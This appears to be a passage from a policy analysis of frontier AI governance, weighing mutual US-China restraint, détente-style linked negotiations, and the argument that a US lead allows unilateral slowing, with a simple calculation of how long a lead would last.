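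In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained on 2 December that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. He also discussed evidence that OpenAI wants to pace frontier development. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest competitors in the industry, were thus still offering to cooperate three months after Amodei's first essay, though neither could bind the other and the US government had not agreed to bind both.

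### Restraint, détente or a longer lead

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Several of the models discussed earlier support this conclusion, provided that both governments regard the catastrophe as bad enough and each expects the other to hold back. Neither government acts as if it believed restraint were in its country's interest. The argument could still be right, because it concerns what would serve the two countries, and governments can misjudge their own interests.

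If they are right, threats mostly don't matter, because two countries that would both rather hold back need evidence about each other's behaviour more than leverage. The tools requested in the employees' letter would then be more useful than another round of chip controls. If they are wrong about how the governments value winning, better verification would only make clear to each side that the other was racing.

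In *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, the historian Niall Ferguson argued for détente, the policy under which the United States and the Soviet Union eased tensions in the 1970s. He said Washington should negotiate with Beijing over arms, trade and AI while continuing to compete. Under détente, neither side has to trust the other or give up its ambitions. A government can also link issues, offering a concession on trade in return for one on weapons. The September summit did this to some extent by combining tariffs, coal and an AI channel in a single set of talks, but the AI part was too small to show whether linking issues could produce real limits.

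Others believe that safety depends on the United States staying ahead. Anthropic has set out two scenarios for 2028 and argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls, and that their main task is not to squander it. On this view, Chinese restraint would be welcome, but American security should not depend on it. A government that follows this advice is competing in the ordinary way rather than bargaining with risk, even if it does so for fear of catastrophe.

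A lead could also make bargaining unnecessary. *America First*, a newsletter article responding to the employees' letter, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development by itself, since it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. An agreement with China seems necessary because of the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If American developers are twelve months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead lasts two years. Because the danger in this case comes mainly from the most advanced systems, the United States could reduce it without any concessions from Beijing.

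How long the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead, which is disputed. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones. If the lead were three months, American companies working at half speed would lose it in six. They would have gained little time for safety work before they had to choose between an agreement with China and a race.
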